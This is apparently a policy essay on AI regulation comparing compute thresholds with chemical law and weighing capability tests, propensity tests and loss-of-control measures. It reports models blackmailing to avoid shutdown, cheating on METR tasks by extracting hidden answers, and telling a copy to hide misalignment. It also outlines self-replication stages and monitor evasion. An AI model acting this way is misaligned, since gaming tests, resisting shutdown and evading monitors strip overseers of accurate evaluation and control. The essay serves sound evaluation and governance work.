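In the Seveso sum, lawmakers give each tonne of a substance a weight of 1/Q, based largely on tests of how the substance poisons, burns or explodes. AI law uses the same kind of fraction, and applies when training operations divided by 10^26 exceed 1. But Q is the same for every general-purpose model, however its developer trained it, and nobody derived it from the harm that an operation does. Seveso III, by contrast, can set different thresholds for different grades of ammonium nitrate because laboratories can test them.

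Adding up compute across models also makes less sense than adding up quantities of a chemical. Two tanks with 3 tonnes of chlorine each can release 6 tonnes, but two models trained separately with 6 × 10^25 operations each don't generally have the abilities of one model trained with twice as much. A total across models could at most indicate how much a developer is able to do.

REACH is a better precedent than Seveso III for a compute threshold. Its tonnage bands require more information as the volume of a substance grows, without assuming that the substance is dangerous, and the information helps officials decide what else is needed. Defenders of compute thresholds similarly describe them as a reason to examine a model. One weakness of the comparison is that the toxicity tests REACH requires are well established, while a compute threshold can trigger an examination for misalignment before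 anyone has agreed on what to measure.

#### What AI law can borrow

Tiers carry over easily to AI regulation, and the American state laws already use them. But those laws give heavier duties to developers with more revenue, whereas chemical rules put a site in the upper tier because it holds more hazardous material. The chemical approach would suggest basing AI tiers on the best available evidence of danger, and using revenue at most to judge how much paperwork a company can handle.

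Addition rules help when a company could split one activity into parts. The state laws already count later training together with the first run. A similar rule could count some of the compute used to train a large model towards a small model trained on its outputs, although lawmakers would have to choose the share. They might also borrow the idea behind the 2 per cent exemption, which depends on both the size of a quantity and what it could set off. A fine-tuning run that uses 1 per cent of a model's compute may be negligible if it teaches the model a company's writing style, but not if it rewards the model for evading a monitor.

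AI writers in this literature cite the supercomputer controls more directly than any other precedent. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites them as a warning and estimates that they were badly misspecified for nearly seven years. Even so, it concedes that President Biden's order almost certainly needed some measure like a compute threshold to work. It recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, review the rule often and let agencies update it quickly.

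The article also describes a later export rule that officials did change quickly. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two chips to comply and sold them there as the A800 and H800. A year later the Commerce Department announced restrictions on those too, which took effect within a week. Nvidia's redesign is a clear case of a company fitting its product to a threshold. The department could act quickly because the limit was in its own regulations, whereas only a legislature can amend the 10^26 threshold in the state laws.

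AI compute thresholds differ from supercomputer export limits in two ways. An outdated export limit mainly burdened companies that sold ordinary machines, and officials could correct that by raising it. An outdated AI threshold may also miss capable models trained with less compute, and raising the threshold would make that problem worse. The second difference is that a company refused an export licence lost a sale, whereas a developer whose model exceeds 10^26 operations can still release it, so an AI threshold that catches too much does less damage.

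Officials could improve a compute threshold by weighting operations by type, as the 2006 formula did. For example, they could count an operation of reinforcement learning as several operations of pre-training. The computer bureau could justify its weights of 0.9 and 0.3 by running programs on both kinds of machine. Researchers could try to set weights for an AI model's abilities in a similar way, by comparing how much each kind of training improves test scores. To set weights for misalignment, they would have to measure how much each kind of training changes a model's tendency to deceive or evade control, and show that the result holds for the next model.

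## Why do rules test what a model can do rather than what it tends to do?

Before any of today's AI safety laws existed, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing both whether a model could cause extreme harm (dangerous capability evaluations) and whether it was inclined to (alignment evaluations). Developers would use both when deciding how to train, release and secure a model. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who worked on the paper, later helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. The Code and the American state laws nevertheless set their limits mainly by capability.

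Rules test capability partly because a capability test can support a stronger claim with far fewer trials than a test of what the model tends to do, but that claim holds only as long as the model keeps failing the test.

### How the two tests work

To test for a capability, testers choose a harmful act and turn it into tasks they can score, such as correcting the mistakes in a laboratory protocol. They then try to get the model's best performance, using better prompts, tools, extra training and more computing time. One common measure, mentioned in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), is whether a model succeeds at least once in five attempts. A model that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts will pass that test about 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^5), so the result depends heavily on the measure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability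 Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats the tools, settings and computing limits as part of the description of what testers evaluated.

If the model still fails with all this help, the testers can argue that it would also fail in ordinary use, where it would have less. In effect, they have estimated an upper limit on what it can do. The argument covers situations that nobody tested, and it doesn't depend on the model's aims. A model that can't break into a network won't do so by accident, for a criminal or for some purpose of its own. The main weakness is that testers can't be sure they tried hard enough to elicit the model's abilities. The model might also hold back on purpose.

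A propensity test measures how often an agent does something, such as switching off the software that monitors it. Testers build situations in which the agent could do this, give it ordinary work without mentioning the monitor, and count the times it does. The resulting rate depends on the mix of situations they chose.

Suppose an agent switches off its monitor once in a million ordinary tasks, but once in a hundred tasks where the monitor keeps blocking its work. If one in a thousand test tasks is blocked this way, the measured rate is about 11 in a million. If one in twenty tasks at a customer's office is blocked this way, the rate there is about 500 in a million. Both figures are correct for the same agent, because the rate depends on how many of its tasks are blocked.

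Testers can't find out what a model tends to do by pushing it harder, as they can with a capability. If they tell an agent to switch off its monitoring, they learn whether it can and whether it obeys, but not whether it would do so unasked. They can instead look for the situations most likely to provoke the behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites a study in which agents from leading developers resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown in up to 96 per cent of runs. Such a result shows that the behaviour exists and what can trigger it. To forecast how often it will happen in real use, testers would also have to know how often agents end up in similar situations.

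### Three million clean trials

Even with a perfect mix of situations, a rare tendency takes an enormous number of trials to rule out. If an agent does something harmful with probability p in each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful act in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen none can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became surprising. By convention, surprising means a chance of 5 per cent:

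(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Trials with no harmful act | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful acts that bound allows in a billion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
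| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a company that saw no harmful behavior in three million trials could not distinguish a model that never behaves that way from one that would do so about a thousand times in a billion tasks.

If each trial takes an agent an hour, 10,000 copies could finish three million trials in under two weeks. Checking the records is harder. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, so a company would have to use another AI system for most of the reading. If that system detects only half of the harmful acts, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

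The assumption that the trials are independent is a bigger problem. A company could reach three million trials by running 300 scenarios 10,000 times each. If the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, these trials provide little more evidence about new scenarios than 300 separate trials would, and up to 1 per cent of new scenarios might still provoke the harmful act. The bound also applies to real use only if the trials resemble it, and before release testers can only guess what real use will look like.

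The same formula applies to capability tests, though a much higher rate is usually acceptable. If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, its success rate is probably below 10 per cent. That may be reassuring enough when the worry is whether an amateur could rely on the model's help, but much less so if an attacker can let it try thousands of times.

### What the rules require

Of all the rules, the EU's Code covers propensities most fully. An appendix, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists fourteen capabilities and ten propensities as possible sources of systemic risk. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness", collusion with other AI systems, and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. They also include more common faults, such as discriminatory bias and a tendency to invent facts.

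Signatories must consider propensities when they identify risks, but as an earlier section described, the Code makes them optional in both evaluations and risk tiers. Its rules on acceptable risk let a company replace risk tiers with other criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk, but not for the risks the Code itself specifies, such as loss of control. A company must therefore define its loss-of-control tiers in terms of capabilities, even if it believes that a model's tendencies are a better guide, though it can add a measure of propensity.

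The Code also calls for rigorous evaluations but sets no numerical standard for them. Under its glossary, evaluations should be good enough "to be used as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A company can show this by documenting how its tests differ from the real world and how varied they are. The Code lists "large enough sample sizes" as an example of good method, but the size needed depends on the acceptable rate of misbehaviour, which the Code leaves to the company to decide.

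Before release, signatories must give the European AI Office a high-level description of the model's propensities and all the evaluation results relevant to understanding its risks. They must also supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, five random runs have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including an example. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to hand over any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but they can only do so if they notice it.

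The American state laws require large developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but not to test what their models tend to do. The closest requirement concerns internally used models that might circumvent oversight, and a company could meet it by describing its monitoring.

| Source of the rule | Force | Capabilities | Propensities | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for models with systemic risk | State-of-the-art evaluation, with no list of tests | No separate duty to test | None for test results |
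| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, as one way to show compliance | Must define the risk tiers | Must be described to the AI Office; optional in tests and tiers | Chosen by the company, with at least one tier the model hasn't reached |
| SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws | Binding on large developers | Must have thresholds | No test required | Chosen by the company |
| Companies' own frameworks | Voluntary at first, but enforceable under the state laws | Usually define the limits | Left to the company | Chosen by the company |

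The last row of the table gives companies a reason to be cautious about making specific promises. Under the state laws, a large developer that promised to withhold any model with a measured deception rate above 1 in 100,000 could be fined for breaking that promise, while a competitor that never mentioned deception rates would not risk that fine.

It is reasonable to leave propensity tests optional, because if the law demanded a number that nobody knows how to measure, companies would supply one anyway and officials might trust it. But the Code could require companies to publish whatever they measure, along with their scenarios and sample sizes, without setting a pass mark. Cost is a weak objection, since the Code's chairs expected only about 5 to 15 providers to fall under the chapter, and these are among the richest companies in the industry. How useful the results would be depends on how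 well anyone can measure a propensity.

### Putting a tendency on a scale

Psychologists who design exams often use item response theory, which estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance of a right answer rises with ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to propensities, where a higher level isn't always better.

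One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model picks the $500 gamble and an over-cautious one takes the $10, so only a model whose aversion to risk falls within a certain band chooses well. They write the chance of success roughly as

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

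Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band, and a controls how sharply success falls off outside it. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and A scales the peak to 1. Suppose the band runs from −2 to 4 and the starting slope is 1, which the method steepens slightly for a band this wide. A model at the midpoint, 1, is certain to succeed, one at −2 succeeds about half the time, and one at −4 succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. If the upper end goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

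The researchers tested twelve language models on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. For each propensity, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, kept easy so that lack of ability would not limit the scores, and had GPT-4.1 estimate the band for each question. They ran every model first with no special instructions and then with seven system prompts (standing instructions) that ranged from pushing it toward one extreme to pushing it toward the other.

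For most models and propensities, the measured value followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. Exceptions included GPT-4o's introversion, at 0.60. This is good evidence that the scale measures something, but it also complicates regulation, because a customer can change a model's propensity substantially by writing a different system prompt. A certificate based on the model's default behaviour might not describe the product the customer built with it.

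They also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right, by adding them to a classifier trained on the abilities each question demands. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities raised AUROC by a negligible 0.0015 when the classifier had been trained on other questions from the same benchmark. The gain was 0.019 when it had not been trained on any questions from that benchmark, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models.

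A gain of 0.019 is small but probably real, and a regulator would want to predict behavior in unfamiliar settings. But the study predicted whether models would answer questions correctly, and none of its four propensities was deception or resistance to oversight. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents doing long tasks, though they haven't tested this yet.

In October, several of the same researchers extended the work in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which defines 28 propensities and provides 8,376 questions for them. The propensities come from research on human psychology and include need for power, conscientiousness, altruism and Machiavellianism. A few of these are closer to misalignment than a preference for red is, though the researchers acknowledge that distinctions drawn from human psychology may not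 hold for artificial agents.

They checked whether GPT-5.1 could recover the band that GPT-4o had intended for each question. GPT-5.1 matched the band exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. They did not use the battery to measure any AI system.

The check suggests that GPT-5.1 could usually tell which way a question leaned, but the second figure is little evidence that it could tell how far. Each question had one of six bands, three for each direction of bias. A rater that could tell only the direction, and always named the middle band, would have been exactly right a third of the time and within one level every time. Both models also came from OpenAI and may share the same blind spots.

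### Answers and actions

All these questions ask a model to choose from a list. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argued in March that such answers are a poor guide to what an AI agent does. An agent is a language model inside a "scaffold", software that gives it information, tools and memory and carries out its commands. To infer an agent's behaviour from a questionnaire, testers have to assume that the bare model's answers still hold when it is in its scaffold, and that answers about the few situations described hold for the many that occur in practice.

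They illustrate the gap with a question about self-copying. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it will. In the agent version, the model reads a stream of office messages about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, including one cheerful email mentioning that a new model will arrive the next day. Nobody tells the agent that it faces a moral choice. It would have to work out what the email means, think of copying itself, and find the tools to do so.

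Some of their evidence is directly relevant. They cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried out the same requests as agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence they cite is weaker because it shows scaffolds changing what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. For example, one model's accuracy on questions about dates rose from about 4 per cent to 27 per cent when it could use tools.

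Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues don't settle it, because they used one set of written questions to predict answers to another. To test the objection, researchers could measure a propensity by questionnaire, run the same models as agents on thousands of tasks, and check whether the models rank in the same order. If they did, regulators would have a test that is easy to run. Otherwise, regulators would have to test agents directly, under several scaffolds, because customers build their own and the developer controls few of them.

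The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to prepare, supports caution about tests of both capabilities and propensities. It says that assessing propensities is useful for judging how likely harm is, but that the science of evaluating either is "not fully mature". Current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model might do. It gives the example of OpenAI's tests in April 2025, which reportedly failed to catch that GPT-4o had become so flattering that it affirmed some users' self-harm. The flattery was a common tendency, which suggests that testers can miss a tendency they don't look for, however many trials they run.

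### When a model passes the capability lines

Capability tests give the strongest assurance when a model fails them. In the rough product n × r × s from the first section, a success rate s close to zero keeps the expected harm small whatever the model's tendencies, so nobody needs a precise estimate of r, the rate of attempts.

Suppose a company runs 3,000 clean propensity trials, which limits the attempt rate r to about one in a thousand, and then lets the model do a million tasks. The model might make up to 1,000 attempts. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the expected number of successes is at most 0.1. If a later model has the same propensity record but succeeds half the time, that limit rises to 500. To bring the limit back to 0.1, the company would have to show that r is below one in five million, which takes about 15 million clean trials.

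Bengio and colleagues report that multiple developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of biological risk from misuse of their models, and that some say the same of cyberattacks. They also report that companies have revised their safety frameworks after models crossed earlier thresholds. Under the Code, a company whose model passes its highest tier must define a higher one, and must say in advance which safeguards each tier requires. After that, the case for releasing the model depends on the safeguards.

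For misuse, a company can test those safeguards by hiring people to attack them. The results so far are discouraging. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the protections of 19 AI products. But those attackers knew what they were trying to get the model to do. With misalignment there may be no attacker, and the danger may come from a situation that neither the developer nor the customer recognises as a test.

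A staged release can collect evidence from real use, so testers don't have to choose realistic situations themselves. After three million tasks without a harmful act among a few trusted customers, a company could expand to 30 million tasks. If the true rate of harmful acts were at the upper bound, that stage would still produce 30 of them. The company might accept 30 deleted files, but not 30 disabled hospital networks. The method also depends on someone noticing the harmful acts.

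Developers can also return to testing capability by assuming that a model might try to escape its safeguards and checking whether it could. They tell the model to defeat its monitoring, help it as much as possible, and see whether it succeeds. The Code leaves room for this because its list of capabilities includes evading human oversight. If the model fails, the developer can again make a claim that doesn't depend on the model's aims, but the claim covers only the safeguards tested and holds only until a more capable model arrives.

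## Can loss of control be turned into numbers a regulator could use?

A developer's test of whether a model can defeat its monitoring covers one set of safeguards. There is no figure for loss of control that a regulator could compare across companies and attach duties to. Researchers have partial measures. They can estimate the length of task a model can finish, whether it could copy itself, how often it breaks rules in tests, how much AI research it can do, and how likely experts think a disaster is.

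### What the European Code asks for

In the Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues list several ways loss of control might arise. Some are propensities, such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Others are closer to capabilities, such as self-replication and building or improving AI models without human help.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension during the drafting of the Code over whether "systemic risk" should mean mainly extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. As a compromise, the Code requires companies to consider a wide range of risks but singles out four: weapons, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls these four a mandatory floor, so a signatory has to assess loss of control even if it thinks its model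 could never cause it.

The company first writes scenarios in which people lose control of the model. It then gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate doesn't have to be a number, and the Code's examples include "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Only the risk tiers have to be measurable, so a company could define a tier as success on half the tasks in some test, record the probability of losing control as "unlikely", and connect the two with an argument. The company must justify that argument to the AI Office, but the Code sets no standard of proof.

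CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must define their tiers in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. It must also tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its justification would stop holding. These conditions could be more informative than the risk estimate. For example, a company might write that its justification fails if a model learns to disable the monitor, and officials could then ask for evidence on that point.

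Under the Code, benchmark scores help determine whether a company can skip independent outside evaluation of a new model for a given risk. The company can skip it if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. This requires that the company foresees no materially different scenario, the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and there is no known difference, including in propensities, that would materially increase the risk. For loss of control, this comparison works only if the benchmarks measure something related to loss of control.

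### What public benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find out which benchmarks these companies reported. It analysed five of these and a newer one, with 194,955 questions in total, and left out tests of coding and mathematics as less relevant to safety. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI each question tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the researchers used it to label the whole set.

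The study by Prandi and colleagues found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or doing AI research. Five questions concerned autonomy and 15 concerned power-seeking. Another 813 fell under misalignment with human intent, but most of these came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories. The categories that the study linked to loss of control contained 844 questions, or 0.4 per cent of all those it examined.

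The zeros are not very surprising, because 59 per cent of the set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, which are unlikely to show whether a model can copy itself. The experts' sample probably contained no questions about evading oversight either, so the agreement scores can't show that Gemini would have identified one. Leaving out coding tests also removed the questions closest to AI research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count the more specialised and often confidential tests that companies use, run by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Their results show that the standard public benchmarks could provide almost no evidence about loss of control.

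Researchers have since built public tests that cover loss of control. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) grouped 1,188 items from 19 existing benchmarks under the Code's four risks and ran them on 18 models. They reworded each item in several ways, in case a model had seen the original in training, and also placed it in a simulated workplace with documents and a conversation history. On their dashboard, developers' loss-of-control scores ranged from 25.2 for Mistral to 75.4 for Anthropic, where 100 is safest.

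Users can combine this safety score, s, with a measure of the model's general capability, c, by choosing a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The weight w runs from 0, where only behaviour counts, to 1, where only capability counts. Suppose two models both have a safety score of 75, but their capability scores are 20 and 50. With w at 0.5, the weaker model scores about 77 and the stronger one about 61. Most rules leave the choice of weight hidden. The formula makes it explicit but doesn't show which weight is right.

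Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when Emmerson and colleagues counted only each model's worst response to an item. Some of that drop comes simply from taking the worst of several responses. A model that behaves badly at random in a tenth of its responses would average 90, but with five versions of each item it would behave badly on at least one version 41 per cent of the time, for a worst-case score of 59. An official comparing two companies' scores would have to check that both had used the same number of versions.

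The loss-of-control part is also the least tested. Human graders checked the AI graders' work on only five loss-of-control responses. Of 21 surveyed people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called a time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, however long the model takes.

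A time horizon of a few hours can support a judgment that loss of control is unlikely soon. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement in terms of "rogue replication" and the automation of AI research. METR also based this conclusion on finding no important changes in how OpenAI built or trained the model.

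In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a figure. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

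| How METR scored cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Suppose, for example, that a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if the testers discard those attempts, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so these tasks are too long for the model under the first method and short enough under the other two. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper bound on the horizon was 11,400 hours,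 or more than five years of full-time work.

If a law had set a limit of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been under it by METR's usual method and over it by the other two. The usual method counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly gets a shorter horizon, which makes it look less capable and therefore safer. Counting cheating as success instead credits the model with work it didn't do. Finding a flaw in a test environment is close to the skill a model would need to escape one, but neither method records it separately.

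METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on expert judgment. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend. OpenAI's staff reviewed the report before publication under the non-disclosure agreement. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

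Even a reliable horizon would be far from a measure of loss-of-control risk, because the 50 per cent success rate is a convention. If a model has a horizon of 11.3 hours and its odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, it would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about seven minutes. The relevant success rate, and therefore the relevant horizon, depends on how well people monitor the model. A misaligned model that had to deceive its monitors without a single slip might be limited to very short schemes, while one that could fail a hundred times unnoticed might manage much longer ones.

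### Whether a model could copy itself

A model that can copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control would be much harder to shut down. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the skills this requires with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. They cover four stages: getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running for a long time.

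When the institute first ran RepliBench on five leading models, it found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. They could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and steal weights protected by simple security. They struggled with the identity checks that some companies require of new customers. The institute later reported that several of these skills had improved in its results from the third quarter of 2025, but only in what it called "controlled, simplified environments". Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the same trend as fast increases in self-replication capabilities, which is accurate for the tests, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about what models can do on the internet.

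RepliBench tests the parts of replication, not the whole operation, so the institute draws limited conclusions from it. If a model can't do the parts, it probably can't replicate, assuming the list of parts is right. If it can do them all, it may or may not be able to put them together. For example, a model that passed each of the four stages 80 per cent of the time would complete all four about 41 per cent of the time if the stages were independent, and real companies would have chances to catch it at each stage.

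This makes a model's failure on RepliBench the most usable evidence in this field. An official could accept it as a reason to ask less of a company, just as a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) can rest on a model's inability to do harm. This evidence has two main weaknesses. A model might find a route the testers didn't think of, such as persuading a person to open an account for it. The tests also use simulated versions of services like payment processors, which may be easier or harder to deceive than the real ones.

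A successful replication test is harder to interpret than a failed one. If a model copied itself to a rented server, the hosting company could notice and switch the machine off within an hour. Before concluding that people would lose control, someone has to judge whether the model would try to replicate, how quickly anyone would notice, and whether they could find every copy.

### How often a model breaks the rules in tests

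Apollo Research and AI developers run propensity tests, which count how often an agent deceives someone, hides something or exceeds its instructions. As the previous section described, the resulting percentage depends on the mix of situations tested, and a clean record is weak evidence about rare behaviour, so the percentage is less suited to a rule than it looks.

The same model can also rank very differently on different tests. On Emmerson and colleagues' index, which averages all four of the Code's risks, GPT-5.6 Sol had the fourth-best average of the 18 models. METR found that the same model cheated more than any other public model it had tested. Both findings may be right, since many of the items in the index present a harmful request and score the response, while METR saw the model break rules during ordinary programming without being asked to. A regulator relying on the index would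 have put GPT-5.6 Sol among the better-behaved models.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that attacks succeeded in 94.0 per cent of its loss-of-control scenarios. It describes this as a measured deficit against the Code, but the Code has no pass mark for such a test. The figure measures how easily somebody can lead an agent into dangerous behaviour, and is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would behave that way unprompted.

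It is hard to tell even whether more recorded misbehaviour means more risk or less. OpenAI told METR about incidents in its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because a company that notices clumsy misbehaviour would probably notice worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought outsiders couldn't settle the question with pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

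If METR is right, a legal limit on the rate of detected misbehaviour could do harm, because the easiest way to meet it might be to train the model against whatever the monitors catch. METR trusted the evidence partly because OpenAI had chosen not to train against the model's written reasoning. METR also warned that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a company could lower its rate by rewriting the test's prompts without changing the model.

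### How much AI research a model can do

Some researchers fear that people will lose control because AI systems improve one another faster than anyone can check the results. UK AISI therefore tests models on simplified AI research tasks, as well as on replication and more basic skills. Its December 2025 report found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and had not reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

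Companies can also measure automation in their own laboratories. Anthropic keeps an index of it and has set its threshold at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. But the share of research that AI does is not a direct measure of the pace of research. If AI takes over a share a of the working time and does that part instantly, while people do the rest as before, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − a). Automating a quarter of the work would therefore speed research up by at most a third, and doubling the pace would require automating at least half.

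Real research could go faster than this limit because AI systems can run experiments that people would never have had time for, or slower if the laboratory runs short of computing power. So a company could report a high share of automation and little acceleration, or the reverse.

Requiring a "sustained" speedup reduces false alarms but delays the response. If progress doubles in speed and a company waits a year to be sure, its models will have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate before the threshold takes effect. Company records, such as who designed which experiment and how long it took, would show the change earlier, but outsiders can check only what the company chooses to show them.

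None of these figures measures whether people still direct the research. A laboratory that keeps its old pace while its engineers approve changes they don't understand might be closer to losing control than one that doubles its pace while its engineers read every important change.

### Risk models and expert probabilities

Other industries deal with rare disasters by breaking them into steps and estimating each one. The non-profit SaferAI and others want AI developers to do the same, using key risk indicators. These are measurable warning signs with limits, and crossing a limit requires a control that meets a stated standard. A bank might watch the share of its loans that are overdue. An AI company might commit to monitoring that catches 99 of every 100 staged escapes if a model passes half the replication tasks. The Code partly does this by linking tiers to safeguards.

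To turn an indicator into a probability of losing control, somebody has to estimate the steps that no test covers. Suppose a company's risk model has four such steps: an AI tries to escape, its monitors miss the attempt, it sets up a lasting copy, and nobody shuts the copy down. If experts put the chance of each step at 1 in 10, given the steps before it, the probability of losing control is 1 in 10,000. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the combined estimate could be off by a factor of about 9, giving a range of roughly 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,100. If the experts share a mistaken assumption, such as that monitors work as well in use as in tests, the errors multiply to a factor of 81, and the range is 1 in 810,000 to 1 in 120.

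Engineers at a chemical plant can narrow such a range with records of how often valves fail. For some steps in a loss-of-control scenario, expert opinion is the only source, and experts disagree enormously. Suppose half of a panel estimates a probability of 1 in 10 and the other half estimates 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 20. The geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for very small probabilities, is 1 in 1,000. The averaging method changes the answer fifty-fold, and choosing different experts could change it as much.

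The exercise can still be useful, because it shows which step contributes most to the risk and which is least certain. If a company finds that its whole safety case depends on its monitors, it knows to test them next. But a figure such as 1 in 10,000 can mislead an official who compares it with another company's without reading the document that explains it.

The EU's AI Office may eventually produce its own risk model. It has put out a €9,080,000 tender for technical help with AI safety, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter, and one of the six lots is for loss of control. Under the AI Office's notice, contractors would hold risk-modelling workshops that produce scenarios "as well as corresponding thresholds", and build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. Keeping the tools private would make it harder for companies to train for the test, but it would also stop outside researchers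 from checking whether the thresholds make sense.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Can officials observe it? | Has anyone validated it against real loss of control? | Is it hard to game? | Could it trigger legal duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task time horizon | Yes, with access to the model | No | No; cheating and holding back both change it | For closer review, while the tasks are long enough |
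| Self-replication tests | Yes, in a sealed test environment | No | Partly; a model could hold back | Yes; failure could lighten duties and success could add them |
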